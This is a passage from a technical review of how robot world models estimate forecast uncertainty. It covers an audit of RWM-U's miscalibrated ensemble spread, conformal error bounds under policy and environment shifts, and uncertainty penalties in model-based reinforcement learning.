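| 20 | 5.7 | 0.07 | 4.1 |

With separate rollouts, the error is 1.4 times the spread after both one step and 20 steps. With the shared mean, the ratio is also 1.4 after one step but rises to 81 after 20. Neither method accounts for a bias common to all members. If all five had a bias of 0.1, the spread would be zero at every step.

The second practice comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), which presents a method called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), which builds on PETS, describes the procedure. PETS starts with many copies of the current state, called particles. For each particle, it predicts a distribution over the next state, draws one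 state from it, and repeats from that state until the horizon. Because of these draws, the final spread of the particles includes the predicted variance as well as the disagreement between models.

The estimated spread depends on whether each particle keeps the same ensemble member throughout the forecast. In the example above, if each particle switched to a randomly chosen member at every step, the biases would partly cancel and the spread after 20 steps would be about 1.0 instead of 4.1. That smaller spread would be right if errors were independent from step to step, but much too small if they persisted.

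Feeding back the mean takes less compute and produces a single future that is easy to display. However, the mean may describe something that no member predicts. If three members predict that the gripper will catch the block and two predict that it will miss, the mean prediction shows the block moving part of the way, and every later prediction starts from that impossible scene.

### RWM-U and its audit

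*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduced RWM-U, a world model for training robot policies from recorded data alone. One recurrent network summarises the last 32 steps, and five small output heads each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. A policy then trains on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds for the ANYmal D robot, and its reward is reduced in proportion to the spread between the heads' predictions.

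Li and colleagues write that the spread "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" and can therefore serve as a trust metric. They also describe uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons" and attribute the low predicted variance to the environment being only slightly random. Their evidence is a graph of the error and both kinds of uncertainty, and they report no correlation or coverage values.

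Those figures come from Singh's audit. Singh tested the trained model that Li and colleagues had released, then rebuilt the system and trained new versions. Before any training, the rebuilt model's losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, so an error in the rebuild is unlikely to explain the results.

The released data consist of ten 20-second recordings of one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh cut them into 20 separate stretches of 400 steps, using the first 32 steps of each as history and forecasting the other 368. Nobody documented which data the released model was trained on, so its training data may include all ten recordings. The evaluation code also gave the model the action from one step too early, which alone raised the one-step error by 55%. Singh corrected this mistake. Li had not replied to a message about it when Singh submitted the paper.

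### The spread ranks errors well

Singh pooled all steps up to step 100 from the 20 rollouts and ranked them by spread and by actual error. The rank correlation was 0.90, so the first part of the trust-metric claim holds, at least for this robot.

A high correlation is less impressive if a simpler signal does as well. Errors usually grow during a rollout, so the step count also ranks them to some extent. The spread did better than the step count at every horizon from 8 steps on. It also did better in the rebuilt ensembles when Singh tested them on unseen recordings.

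A baseline that is harder to beat is how much the predicted state changes from one step to the next, which takes almost no computation. On 70 shorter stretches of 100 forecast steps, the linear correlation with error was 0.68 for the spread and 0.40 for this baseline. Over the full 368 steps, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.47, a difference too small to confirm with 20 rollouts.

Some rollouts are also harder to predict than others throughout. When Singh removed both the differences between rollouts and the general growth of error with time, the correlation between spread and error over 368 steps fell from 0.61 to 0.42. The spread is therefore better at identifying which rollouts will go wrong than when they will. An operator could use it to reject the worst of ten candidate plans, but should be more careful about using it to decide when to stop trusting the chosen plan.

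### The spread is far too small

To check whether the spread was the right size, Singh counted how often the true value fell within one spread of the prediction. If errors are Gaussian and the spread is calibrated, this one-sigma coverage is 68%, and the average absolute error is 0.80 times the spread.

| Forecast steps | Average error divided by average spread | One-sigma coverage |
|---|---|---|
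| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% |

If the spread suggests that the robot's forward speed is accurate to within a centimetre per second, the typical error over 100 steps would be about a third of a metre per second. The spread understates the error for most of the 45 predicted numbers.

Part of the shortfall exists after a single step, when the model's input is still a true measurement and no error has accumulated. One reason is that the five heads share about 89% of the parameters behind each prediction. If the shared part of the network doesn't detect that a foot is slipping, no head can account for it, and all five will probably make similar wrong forecasts.

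To test how much this matters, Singh compared rebuilt ensembles of the same design with an ensemble of five separately trained models, still feeding the mean back to every member. Over 100 steps on unseen recordings, average error divided by average spread fell from 10.5 to 5.2 with the separate models, and coverage rose from 8% to 15%. Roughly 70% of the improvement came from a wider spread and the rest from more accurate predictions. The separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, which may account for some of the gain. When Singh made the two ensembles the same size, the gain was similar, but four rollouts were too few to confirm it.

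Training models separately doesn't remove the errors they share. After one step, the average squared error of the five separately trained models was still 2.6 times what their spread implied. They had the same design and learned from the same recordings, so they probably made some of the same mistakes, like the shared part of the bias in the block example. Any randomness in the robot's movement would also add to the error, but the spread between the models' average predictions doesn't include it.

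The rest of the shortfall comes from feeding every head the ensemble mean. On Singh's two held-out recordings, the released model's spread grew only 1.6-fold between 1 and 368 steps, while its error grew 13-fold. When Singh let each head follow its own rollout, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed about three-quarters of the gap between error and spread on a logarithmic scale, which implies that the ratio of error to spread fell from 33 to about 2.4. Two scores that penalise ranges that are too wide or too narrow also improved.

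| Ensemble | Squared error after one step, relative to what the spread implies | One-sigma coverage over 100 steps, separate rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Released RWM-U model | 174 times | 33% |
| Rebuilt, five heads on a shared network | 7.6 times | 46% |
| Five separately trained models | 2.6 times | 60% |

The last two rows come from only four rollouts. When all ten recordings were held out in turn, coverage was 42% for the shared network and 48% for an ensemble of three separate models. So separate rollouts and separate training both help, but the ranges are still too narrow even with both.

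These results contradict the claim about long horizons, but only for the released evaluation code. During policy training, RWM-U instead follows a single ensemble member in each simulated environment, and Singh didn't test this version. The spread at each step would probably still compare five heads given the same history, and if so, it would also leave out accumulated error.

### Why the predicted variance collapsed

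The heads' predicted standard deviations were much worse than the spread. After one step, they were on average 1,827 times smaller than the released model's actual errors. This follows from the training loss. Instead of using the likelihood, the code draws a random prediction from each head's distribution,

$$
\hat y = \mu + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),
$$

and penalises its squared distance from the true outcome $y$. Averaged over the random draws, the penalty is

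$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma\epsilon-y)^2\big]
&= (\mu-y)^2 + 2\sigma(\mu-y)\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2]\\
&= (\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2,
\end{aligned}
$$

because $\epsilon$ has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Whatever the prediction $\mu$ and however large its error, a smaller $\sigma$ always lowers the penalty, so the best value is zero. For a typical error of 0.2, the likelihood would favour $\sigma = 0.2$.

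The code also keeps $\sigma$ between two learned limits, with a separate penalty on the gap between them. The penalty lowers the upper limit towards the lower one but does not affect the lower limit, so nothing stops $\sigma$ from shrinking.

Li and colleagues attributed the low variance to an environment with little randomness. The robot recordings alone can't rule this out, since a correct estimate would also be low if the robot's movements were nearly deterministic. Singh therefore trained the same kind of output head on artificial data with known noise that was 25 times stronger at one end of the input range than at the other. With the released loss, $\sigma$ was 22 times too small and hardly varied across the range.

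The released code contains the likelihood as an unused option. With it, the typical $\sigma$ was 0.98 times the true noise level, although $\sigma$ captured only a small part of the variation. On the robot data, the likelihood raised one-step coverage of the predicted range from 12% to 43% for single models on the two unseen recordings. Coverage over 100 steps was still only 10%, because each $\sigma$ describes the error of one step and excludes the error accumulated over earlier steps.

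The collapse does not directly affect RWM-U's penalty, which uses only the spread. Li confirmed to Singh that the predicted variance is only for analysis, and that the spread should be a standard deviation, as in the code, not a variance, as in the paper's formula. In a PETS-style rollout, which draws from each predicted distribution, a collapsed variance would remove nearly all the randomness from the particles. PETS itself trains with the likelihood. Singh examined ten public code repositories with this kind of variance output and found the faulty loss in only one, as an option.

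The released model's variance settings remain unexplained. Training at the learning rate in the released code would take at least 45,737 steps to reach them, but the paper reports 2,500. Li told Singh that the released code differs by several revisions from the version that trained the model. The derivation doesn't depend on this discrepancy, but the exact figure of 1,827 may reflect a training history that nobody outside the project can reproduce.

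### Rescaling the spread by horizon

If the spread ranks errors well but has the wrong size, an engineer can try to correct the size with recorded outcomes. For each horizon $h$, they find the factor $c_h$ for which 68% of the errors satisfy

$$
|\text{error}| \le c_h\,u,
$$

and multiply later spreads by that factor. Singh fitted the factors for the released model on nine recordings, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for every recording.

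| Forecast steps | Factor needed | One-sigma coverage, a factor for each horizon | One-sigma coverage, the one-step factor throughout | Two-sigma coverage, a factor for each horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3–6.8 | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 10.4–12.4 | 68% | 51% | 85% |
| 32 | 16.4–18.8 | 68% | 37% | 85% |
| 100 | 28.9–31.9 | 68% | 27% | 84% |
| 368 | 40.3–43.0 | 68% | 21% | 84% |

When fitted on all the data, the factor is 6.6 after one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. A single factor can't work at every horizon, because the error grows much faster than the spread. With a separate factor for each horizon, one-sigma coverage is almost exactly right.

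Even after rescaling, the two-sigma range contains only about 84% of true values, while a calibrated Gaussian range would contain 95%. The errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large errors are more common. Rescaling can fit the range to typical errors, but it can't change the shape of the distribution. For a robot walking near a ledge, the rare large errors matter most. An engineer who needs a 95% range should choose the scaling factor so that the range covers 95% of the errors, which is close to what conformal prediction does.

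Results were mixed on recordings not used to train the model. Singh trained rebuilt ensembles on eight recordings at a time, fitted the factors on one of the remaining two, and tested them on the other. Coverage came within ten percentage points of the target in only 72 of 180 tests. When Singh pooled the results over 100 steps, coverage was 67%, almost exactly on target, because ranges that were too wide in some cases offset ranges that were too narrow in others. An operator deals with one walk at a time, so 72 out of 180 is the more relevant figure. Fitting the factors on a single recording is a severe test, though, and more calibration data might make them more reliable.

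The factors are specific to each trained model. When Singh applied the released model's factors to a rebuilt model, or vice versa, coverage usually changed by more than ten points. An engineer who retrains the model therefore has to refit the factors.

Another approach is to train models with the aim of making their uncertainty grow with the forecast horizon. *Learning to Be Uncertain* proposes doing this with a probabilistic ensemble, for models that learn from videos without recorded actions. This could avoid a separate correction for each horizon, but the predicted ranges would still need to be compared with real outcomes.

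It isn't clear how much the wrong scale harms RWM-U's policies, since Singh didn't train any. If the spread were too small by the same factor everywhere, a larger penalty weight would correct it, but no single weight can correct for a factor that rises from 6.6 to 31 within one imagined rollout. Singh also found that rescaling by horizon didn't change the order of the total penalties. Rescaling may therefore matter little for choosing between rollouts with equal rewards, and more when the rollout with the higher reward also has the less certain forecast.

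## Setting error bounds that hold for the policy in use

An operator who must keep a block at least 30 millimetres from the table's edge has to know how far off the forecast might be. Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound and guarantees how often the bound will hold, whatever the model or the distribution of its errors. The guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same process as the recorded ones, so it can fail as soon as the robot switches to a new policy.

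### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs recordings that played no part in training the model. Suppose an engineer sets aside nine pushes, has the model forecast where each block will stop, and measures the errors. From smallest to largest, in millimetres, they are

$$
2,\; 3,\; 4,\; 5,\; 6,\; 7,\; 9,\; 12,\; 20.
$$

With $n$ errors and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the bound is the error at position

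$$
k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,
$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 80% coverage, $k$ is 8 and the bound is 12 millimetres, so the engineer draws a circle of that radius around each new forecast. For 90% coverage, the bound is 20 millimetres. For 95%, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the bound is infinite. Nine pushes are too few to support a 95% bound.

To see why this works, add the new push to the other nine. If all ten come from the same process, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It is at most 12 millimetres exactly when it is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8 in 10. In general,

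$$
P\big(e_{n+1} \le e_{(k)}\big) \ge 1-\alpha,
$$

where $e_{n+1}$ is the new error and $e_{(k)}$ the $k$-th smallest recorded one. The only condition is that the $n+1$ errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The model doesn't have to be good, since a bad one simply gets a wide bound.

The probability that the bound holds is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. A different nine pushes would have given a different bound. The true coverage of an 80% bound from nine cases has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 for a 90% bound from 500 cases. Averaging over new cases can also hide consistent failures. If one push in ten sends the block into a corner, a 90% bound could hold for all the other pushes and fail for every push into a corner.

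Engineers can also divide the errors by the ensemble's spread before applying the method, much like the rescaling in the RWM-U audit, so that the bound is wider where the models' predictions differ more.

### The cost of bounding a whole rollout

Errors within a rollout depend on each other. If the gripper misses the block at step 5, every later forecast of the block's position is wrong too. An engineer who ranks the 2,000 errors from twenty 100-step rollouts as exchangeable cases will therefore trust the bound far too much.

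Taking only the error at step 20 from each rollout gives a valid bound for step 20. Repeating this for every step gives 20 valid bounds, but they don't determine how often a whole rollout stays inside all of them. If each bound holds for 90% of rollouts, all 20 hold together for only 12% when misses are independent, and for 90% when the misses all fall in the same rollouts.

One way to cover the whole rollout is to divide the permitted failures among the steps. A 90% guarantee over 20 steps then requires 99.5% at each step, however the errors depend on each other. For Gaussian errors, this widens the bound from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations. A finite bound also requires at least 199 calibration rollouts. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, warn that such bounds can be overly conservative. The excess width is greatest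 when misses cluster in a few bad rollouts.

The alternative is to give each rollout a single score, its largest error. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this for the predicted paths of pedestrians. Errors within a rollout may then depend on each other in any way, because, as *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) points out, the complete error trajectory counts as one sample. Nine rollouts are enough for a finite 90% bound. But the largest error usually comes near the end, so the bound is far too wide for the first steps. Ma and colleagues therefore use a weighted maximum that other researchers had proposed:

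$$
s = \max(w_1 e_1, \dots, w_T e_T)
$$

If $q$ is the conformal bound on $s$, the bound at step $t$ is $q/w_t$, so small weights on late steps allow large errors there without widening the early bounds. The engineer has to choose the weights using different rollouts from those used to compute $q$.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) combine bounds on single steps with a calculation of how errors spread. Their model is a small JEPA similar to LeWM. They bound its one-step error, dividing the permitted failures among the steps, and then compute every latent state the robot could reach if each step's error stayed within its bound. The planner accepts a plan only if all of these states are safe. In one simulated task, the gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres while carrying a cube. It did so in 94% of trials, compared with 31% when the planner applied the same constraints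 only to the forecast. With about 35 trials per task, this difference is too large to be chance.

The guarantee from Nath and colleagues assumes that errors during planned motion are exchangeable with the calibration errors. But the calibration data come from randomised rollouts, whereas the planner selects its own actions. Nath and colleagues keep the planner inside the region that the calibration data cover, but it may still favour the states and actions in that region where the model is least accurate.

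### How a new policy breaks the guarantee

Suppose the old policy pushes gently 90% of the time and hard 10% of the time, and every hard push has a larger forecast error than every gentle one. Out of 100 calibration pushes, 90 are gentle and 10 are hard. The 90% bound is the 91st smallest error, which is the smallest error among the hard pushes.

A new policy pushes hard half the time. The bound still holds for every gentle push but fails for nearly all the hard ones, so coverage drops to about 55%. The drop comes only from the changed mix of pushes, since the model, the table and the typical error for each kind of push are the same as before.

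Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, show how to correct for this. Let $d(s)$ be how often the robot is in state $s$ when it makes a forecast, $\pi(a \mid s)$ how often the policy chooses action $a$ there, and $K(y \mid s,a)$ the probability of outcome $y$. The frequency of each combination under the old and new policies is

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{\text{old}}(s,a,y) &= d_{\text{old}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,K(y \mid s,a)\\
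p_{\text{new}}(s,a,y) &= d_{\text{new}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\,K(y \mid s,a).
\end{aligned}
$$

The environment is the same, so $K$ cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$
w(s,a) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s,a,y)}{p_{\text{old}}(s,a,y)} = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}
$$

The weight $w$ doesn't depend on the outcome, so it is available before the robot moves. For any bound $q$, the share of errors below $q$ under the new policy equals the weighted share under the old one:

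$$
P_{\text{new}}(e \le q) = \sum_{s,a,y} p_{\text{old}}(s,a,y)\,w(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[e \le q] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[e \le q]\big]
$$

The engineer can therefore keep the old errors and count each one $w$ times. For a new case $x$, the bound is the smallest $q$ for which

$$
\frac{\sum_{i:\,e_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.
$$

The extra $w(x)$ in the denominator corresponds to the $+1$ in the ordinary formula. If the new case has more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight, the bound is infinite.

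In the example, each gentle push gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each hard push gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The bound moves up to the ninth smallest of the ten hard errors, and coverage returns to about 91%. The price is that ten pushes now carry half the weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$
\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},
$$

which falls from 100 to 36.

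For a single decision from the same starting situations, the state ratio is 1, so only the action ratio is needed. Later in deployment, the new policy also takes the robot to different states, and their exact frequencies are unknown. Weighting whole rollouts is even harder because the action ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose each of 20 recorded actions, the rollout gets a weight of about a million. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to compute, particularly in high dimensions, and that this has limited the practical use of these methods.

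Mittal and Gupta estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish the old policy's states and actions from the new policy's. If the training data has equal numbers of both, and the classifier assigns probability $h$ to a state and action coming from the new policy, the weight is $h/(1-h)$, so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. This requires states and actions from the new policy but no outcomes. With estimated weights, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ minus the total variation distance between the new policy's true distribution and the one the weights imply. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions assign to the same event.

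### The test on robot recordings

Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a released world model that predicts image features, without retraining it. They used 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes of a real Franka robot arm picking up, pushing or folding objects. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the predicted features and those of the real next frame.

Mittal and Gupta resampled the transitions rather than running a new policy on the robot. They ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved, on a scale $g$ from −1 to 1, and drew "old" cases in proportion to $e^{-\lambda g}$ and "new" ones in proportion to $e^{\lambda g}$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more small movements in the old data and more large ones in the new data. Larger movements had larger errors (rank correlation 0.82), so coverage was bound to fall. They drew 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test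 cases, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

| Shift $\lambda$ | Ordinary conformal | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | ESS, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held only 55%. Learned weights raised this to 90.9% but made the bounds 36% wider.

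Capping large weights is a common way to stop a few cases from dominating. Here it raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%. The capped weights correspond to a policy that makes fewer large movements than the new one, so the bound is right for that policy instead.

The learned weights matched the true weights almost perfectly largely because of the experiment's design. The classifier received only $g$, which Mittal and Gupta had used to create the shift, and the classifier's mathematical form was exactly right for that shift. A real change of policy alters many things at once, and a classifier would have to find them in thousands of image features. The calibration and test cases also came from the same 192 transitions. The experiment therefore confirms that changing the mix breaks the guarantee and that good weights restore it, but it is weak evidence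 that engineers can learn good weights for a real policy.

The method also covers only one-step forecasts, and it doesn't work where the old policy has no data. If the old recordings contain no steel blocks, calculating the weight for a steel block would require dividing by zero. An unrestricted classifier might assign such a case an enormous weight, which would make the bound infinite and warn the operator. Mittal and Gupta restrict the classifier's probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95, so no weight can exceed 19. With 500 calibration cases of average weight 1, the steel block would get a finite bound even though no data on steel blocks supports it.

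In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) let a simulated car and quadcopter leave the region their data cover. They give less weight to recorded errors farther from the planned state and action. Their guarantee is then weakened by a term for how much the error distributions differ, and this term is generally unknown.

### When the bound itself changes the policy

When a robot plans with an error bound, changing the bound changes the robot's behaviour, which in turn changes the prediction errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which this leads to failure. A vehicle starts at a position $x$ between 0 and 1 and must never go below 0. The model predicts a speed of $u$ for a command $u$, but the true speed is $-(1+x)u$, so the vehicle moves in the opposite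 direction to the command.

During calibration, the policy always sends the same negative command, and the vehicle moves away from the edge every time. The conformal bound $r$ on the model's error is valid for this policy. An engineer then builds a controller that should stay safe for any error up to $r$. At the edge, it sends a command of at least $r$, which would keep the vehicle from crossing if the model's error were at most $r$. But the real vehicle drives over the edge, and the model's error at that moment is at least $2r$.

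Both of the group's papers address this by working in episodes. In each episode, the engineer runs the current policy, recalibrates the bound on its rollouts, and widens it by the most that the next policy change could add to the error. This requires a safe initial policy and a known limit on how strongly the environment reacts to changed actions. For a pushing robot, that limit could be so high that the bound is useless, because a millimetre can decide whether the gripper touches the block.

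### When the environment changes

If someone spills water on the table, the same push sends the block further. The old errors no longer describe pushes on this table, whatever weights they get. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, instead adjust the bound during operation with adaptive conformal inference. After every step, the robot compares the predicted latent state with the one encoded from the new observation and updates

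$$
\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - m_t),
$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is now a step size. The next bound is roughly the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of the errors so far. With their settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and so widens the bound, and a hit raises it by 0.01.

For any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

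$$
\frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda} = \frac{17}{T}.
$$

After 170 steps, the share of bounds that hold is within 10 percentage points of the target. This describes the long run, so an operator can't use it to tell whether the next bound will hold. Infinite bounds on 80% of the steps and empty ones on the rest would also put the share within that range.

In one test, a simulated car crossed a slippery patch that was missing from the training data and raised the car's speed by half. Disagreement within an ensemble stayed low inside the patch, but the observed error rose sharply as soon as the car entered. The car had to enter the patch before the error rose, however, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive.

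They also cap the bound, because a very wide one includes latent states that correspond to no real scene. They set the cap from calibration rollouts, so the combined guarantee again requires exchangeability. This guarantee can also be loose. Under the settings for their experiments on a real arm, it is only that, with 75% probability, the error will exceed the bound in at most 45% of steps plus the $17/T$ term.

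### Bounds for the situation at hand

A conformal bound with the right average coverage may still be too wide for an easy push and too narrow for a hard one. An engineer can group similar forecasts and estimate the errors for each group, but can't measure coverage for one exact scene, because the same scene hardly ever occurs twice.

*CondUQ* (Wang, Wang and Zhan, 2026) trains a network to find the groups without labels. For LeWM on the PushT task, the network uses the predicted latent states to assign each forecast to one of 12 groups. Training favours groups whose errors follow a Gaussian distribution, and a second term spreads the forecasts over all the groups. In a test without this term, eight groups stayed empty and one of the other four received 78% of the forecasts. Wang and colleagues then freeze the network and fit a Gaussian to each group's errors on calibration data.

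They applied this to five-step forecasts of the T-shaped block's orientation, which they read from the latent states with a decoder, so the errors include the decoder's own. At the fifth step, the standard deviation of the error ranged from 6.12° in the easiest group to 99.48° in the hardest, a difference that a single figure for all forecasts would hide. If we treat the errors in both groups as Gaussian, 90% lie within about 10° of the group's mean in the easiest group and 164° in the hardest. Forecasts in the hardest group are almost worthless, since guessing the orientation at random would give a standard deviation of about 104°.

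The hardest group's errors were still not Gaussian, so the range an operator most needs is the least reliable. The calibration data may also make the fit look better than it is. Wang and colleagues cut 95,000 trajectories into 8 million short windows and used about 80% of each trajectory's windows for training and the rest for calibration, so both sets contain nearly identical moments. They show how well the fitted distributions match the errors but give no coverage figures for new trajectories.

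CondUQ has no guarantee like that of conformal prediction, but an engineer could combine the two by freezing the groups and running split conformal prediction separately in each one. A 90% bound would need at least nine independent cases per group. The guarantee would then hold on average within each group.

Such bounds would also hold under some changes of policy. A separate bound for hard pushes holds without weights, whether they make up 10% or 50% of all pushes. It fails if the new policy changes what happens within a group, for example by aiming its hard pushes at the block's corner instead of its side. Wang and colleagues leave conditions outside their calibration data to future work.

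## Deciding whether to act on a forecast

To decide what the robot should do, an operator who has an error bound can write down which part of the forecast the plan relies on, how many steps ahead it looks, and how large an error it can tolerate. Suppose the block must stay at least 30 millimetres from the table's edge, and the model predicts that a firm push will leave it 50 millimetres away after 20 steps. The plan relies on that distance and can tolerate an error of 20 millimetres towards the edge. If the error bound at step 20 is 35 millimetres, the robot shouldn't carry out the whole plan.

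The robot may still be able to carry out part of the planned push. Suppose the model predicts that the block will be 70 millimetres from the edge at step 5, with an error bound of 8 millimetres. The robot can make the first five steps, take a new picture and forecast again, as long as it could still stop the block in time after step 5. A gentler push might also work. If the model predicts that it will leave the block 80 millimetres from the edge, even an error of 35 millimetres is acceptable.

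| Response | When it makes sense | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The bound is within the tolerance at every step | The bound comes from a different policy |
| Shorten the horizon | The early steps are within the tolerance, and the robot can still stop after them | The shorter forecast ends before a delayed hazard appears |
| Observe again | A new picture could settle the doubt, for example about a hidden object | The doubt comes from randomness, which no picture removes |
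| Choose a safer plan | Another candidate leaves a larger margin | Every candidate is unsafe |
| Hand over | No plan is within the tolerance, and there is time for someone to step in | The person comes too late or trusts a wrong forecast |

Most forecast errors don't affect this choice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, calls an error decision-critical if it changes something that matters for safety, such as whether a plan is feasible, how the plans rank, or which action the robot takes. A forecast that draws a shadow 50 millimetres out of place is harmless here, but one that places the block 21 millimetres too far from the edge would make an unsafe push look safe.

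### Why a planner seeks out model errors

A planner's favourite plan tends to have a worse forecast than a typical plan. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, all with a true value of 0, and the predicted values have independent errors with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a plan picked at random, the prediction is right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and the expected value of that prediction is

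$$
\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 100\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx \approx 2.5,
$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ the probability of a value below $x$. The chosen plan therefore looks about 2.5 better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for decisions in general. With three options the expected disappointment is 0.85, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2, so searching harder makes it worse.

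If all the plans are equally good, the robot loses nothing by picking the wrong one, but it can lose when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose 50 plans push a familiar wooden block, with typical prediction errors of 0.1, and 50 push an unfamiliar steel one, with typical errors of 1. Suppose also that the wooden plans are truly no better than doing nothing, and the steel plans are worse by 1. The best steel plan will still look about 1.2 better than doing nothing, while the best wooden plan will look only about 0.2 better, so the planner will nearly always push the steel block.

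*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) calls this model exploitation. A policy trained on imagined rollouts can also exploit the model's errors, because training shifts it towards whatever the model overrates. An error that affects all plans equally does no harm, since it leaves their order unchanged. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so 100 variations on one push will produce less than the full 2.5.

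Wang and colleagues assign fault based on the model's uncertainty estimate. If the estimate was low for the steel block, the estimate itself is at fault. If it was high and the planner didn't take it into account, the planner is at fault.

### Penalising uncertain plans

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$
\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)
$$

Here $u$ is the model's uncertainty about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the planner or policy is. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced this penalty for policies that learn only from recordings, and showed when it gives a guarantee. Let $V(s')$ be the true reward still to come from the next state $s'$, $T$ the true dynamics and $\hat T$ the model's. The model overrates an action by

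$$
G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V(s')].
$$

Let $\hat\eta$ be the policy's total reward in the model and $\eta$ its total reward in reality. The difference between them is the sum of these errors over a rollout in the model, discounted by $\gamma$:

$$
\hat\eta - \eta = \gamma \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big]
$$

If $|G|$ is at most $c\,u$ for some constant $c$, then setting $\lambda = \gamma c$ makes the penalised total a lower bound on the real total. A policy that scores well after the penalty must therefore also do well in reality.

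The guarantee requires a large penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, future reward can reach 100, so $c$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 99. If the model's distribution over next states is off by 1% in total variation distance, the penalty is 0.99, which cancels almost all the reward available in that step. The guarantee also requires that $u$ never understate the model's error, and nobody can verify this from recordings alone. Yu and colleagues' practical version estimates $u$ from the variance that the networks predict. If that variance collapsed, as it did in RWM-U, the penalty would vanish.

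MOReL uses a hard limit instead. It divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is provably small, and unknown ones. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown pair, it enters a halt state that it can never leave and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

Suppose a plan has ten steps with a reward of 1 each, and the uncertainty is 3 at the fourth step and 0 elsewhere. With $\lambda = 1$, MOPO scores the plan at 7 and prefers it to a fully familiar plan worth 6. MOReL would halt the rollout at the fourth step if its limit were below 3, and would choose the familiar plan. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in how their penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. The hard limit may be better for a robot near the table's edge, because one bad step can be irreversible.

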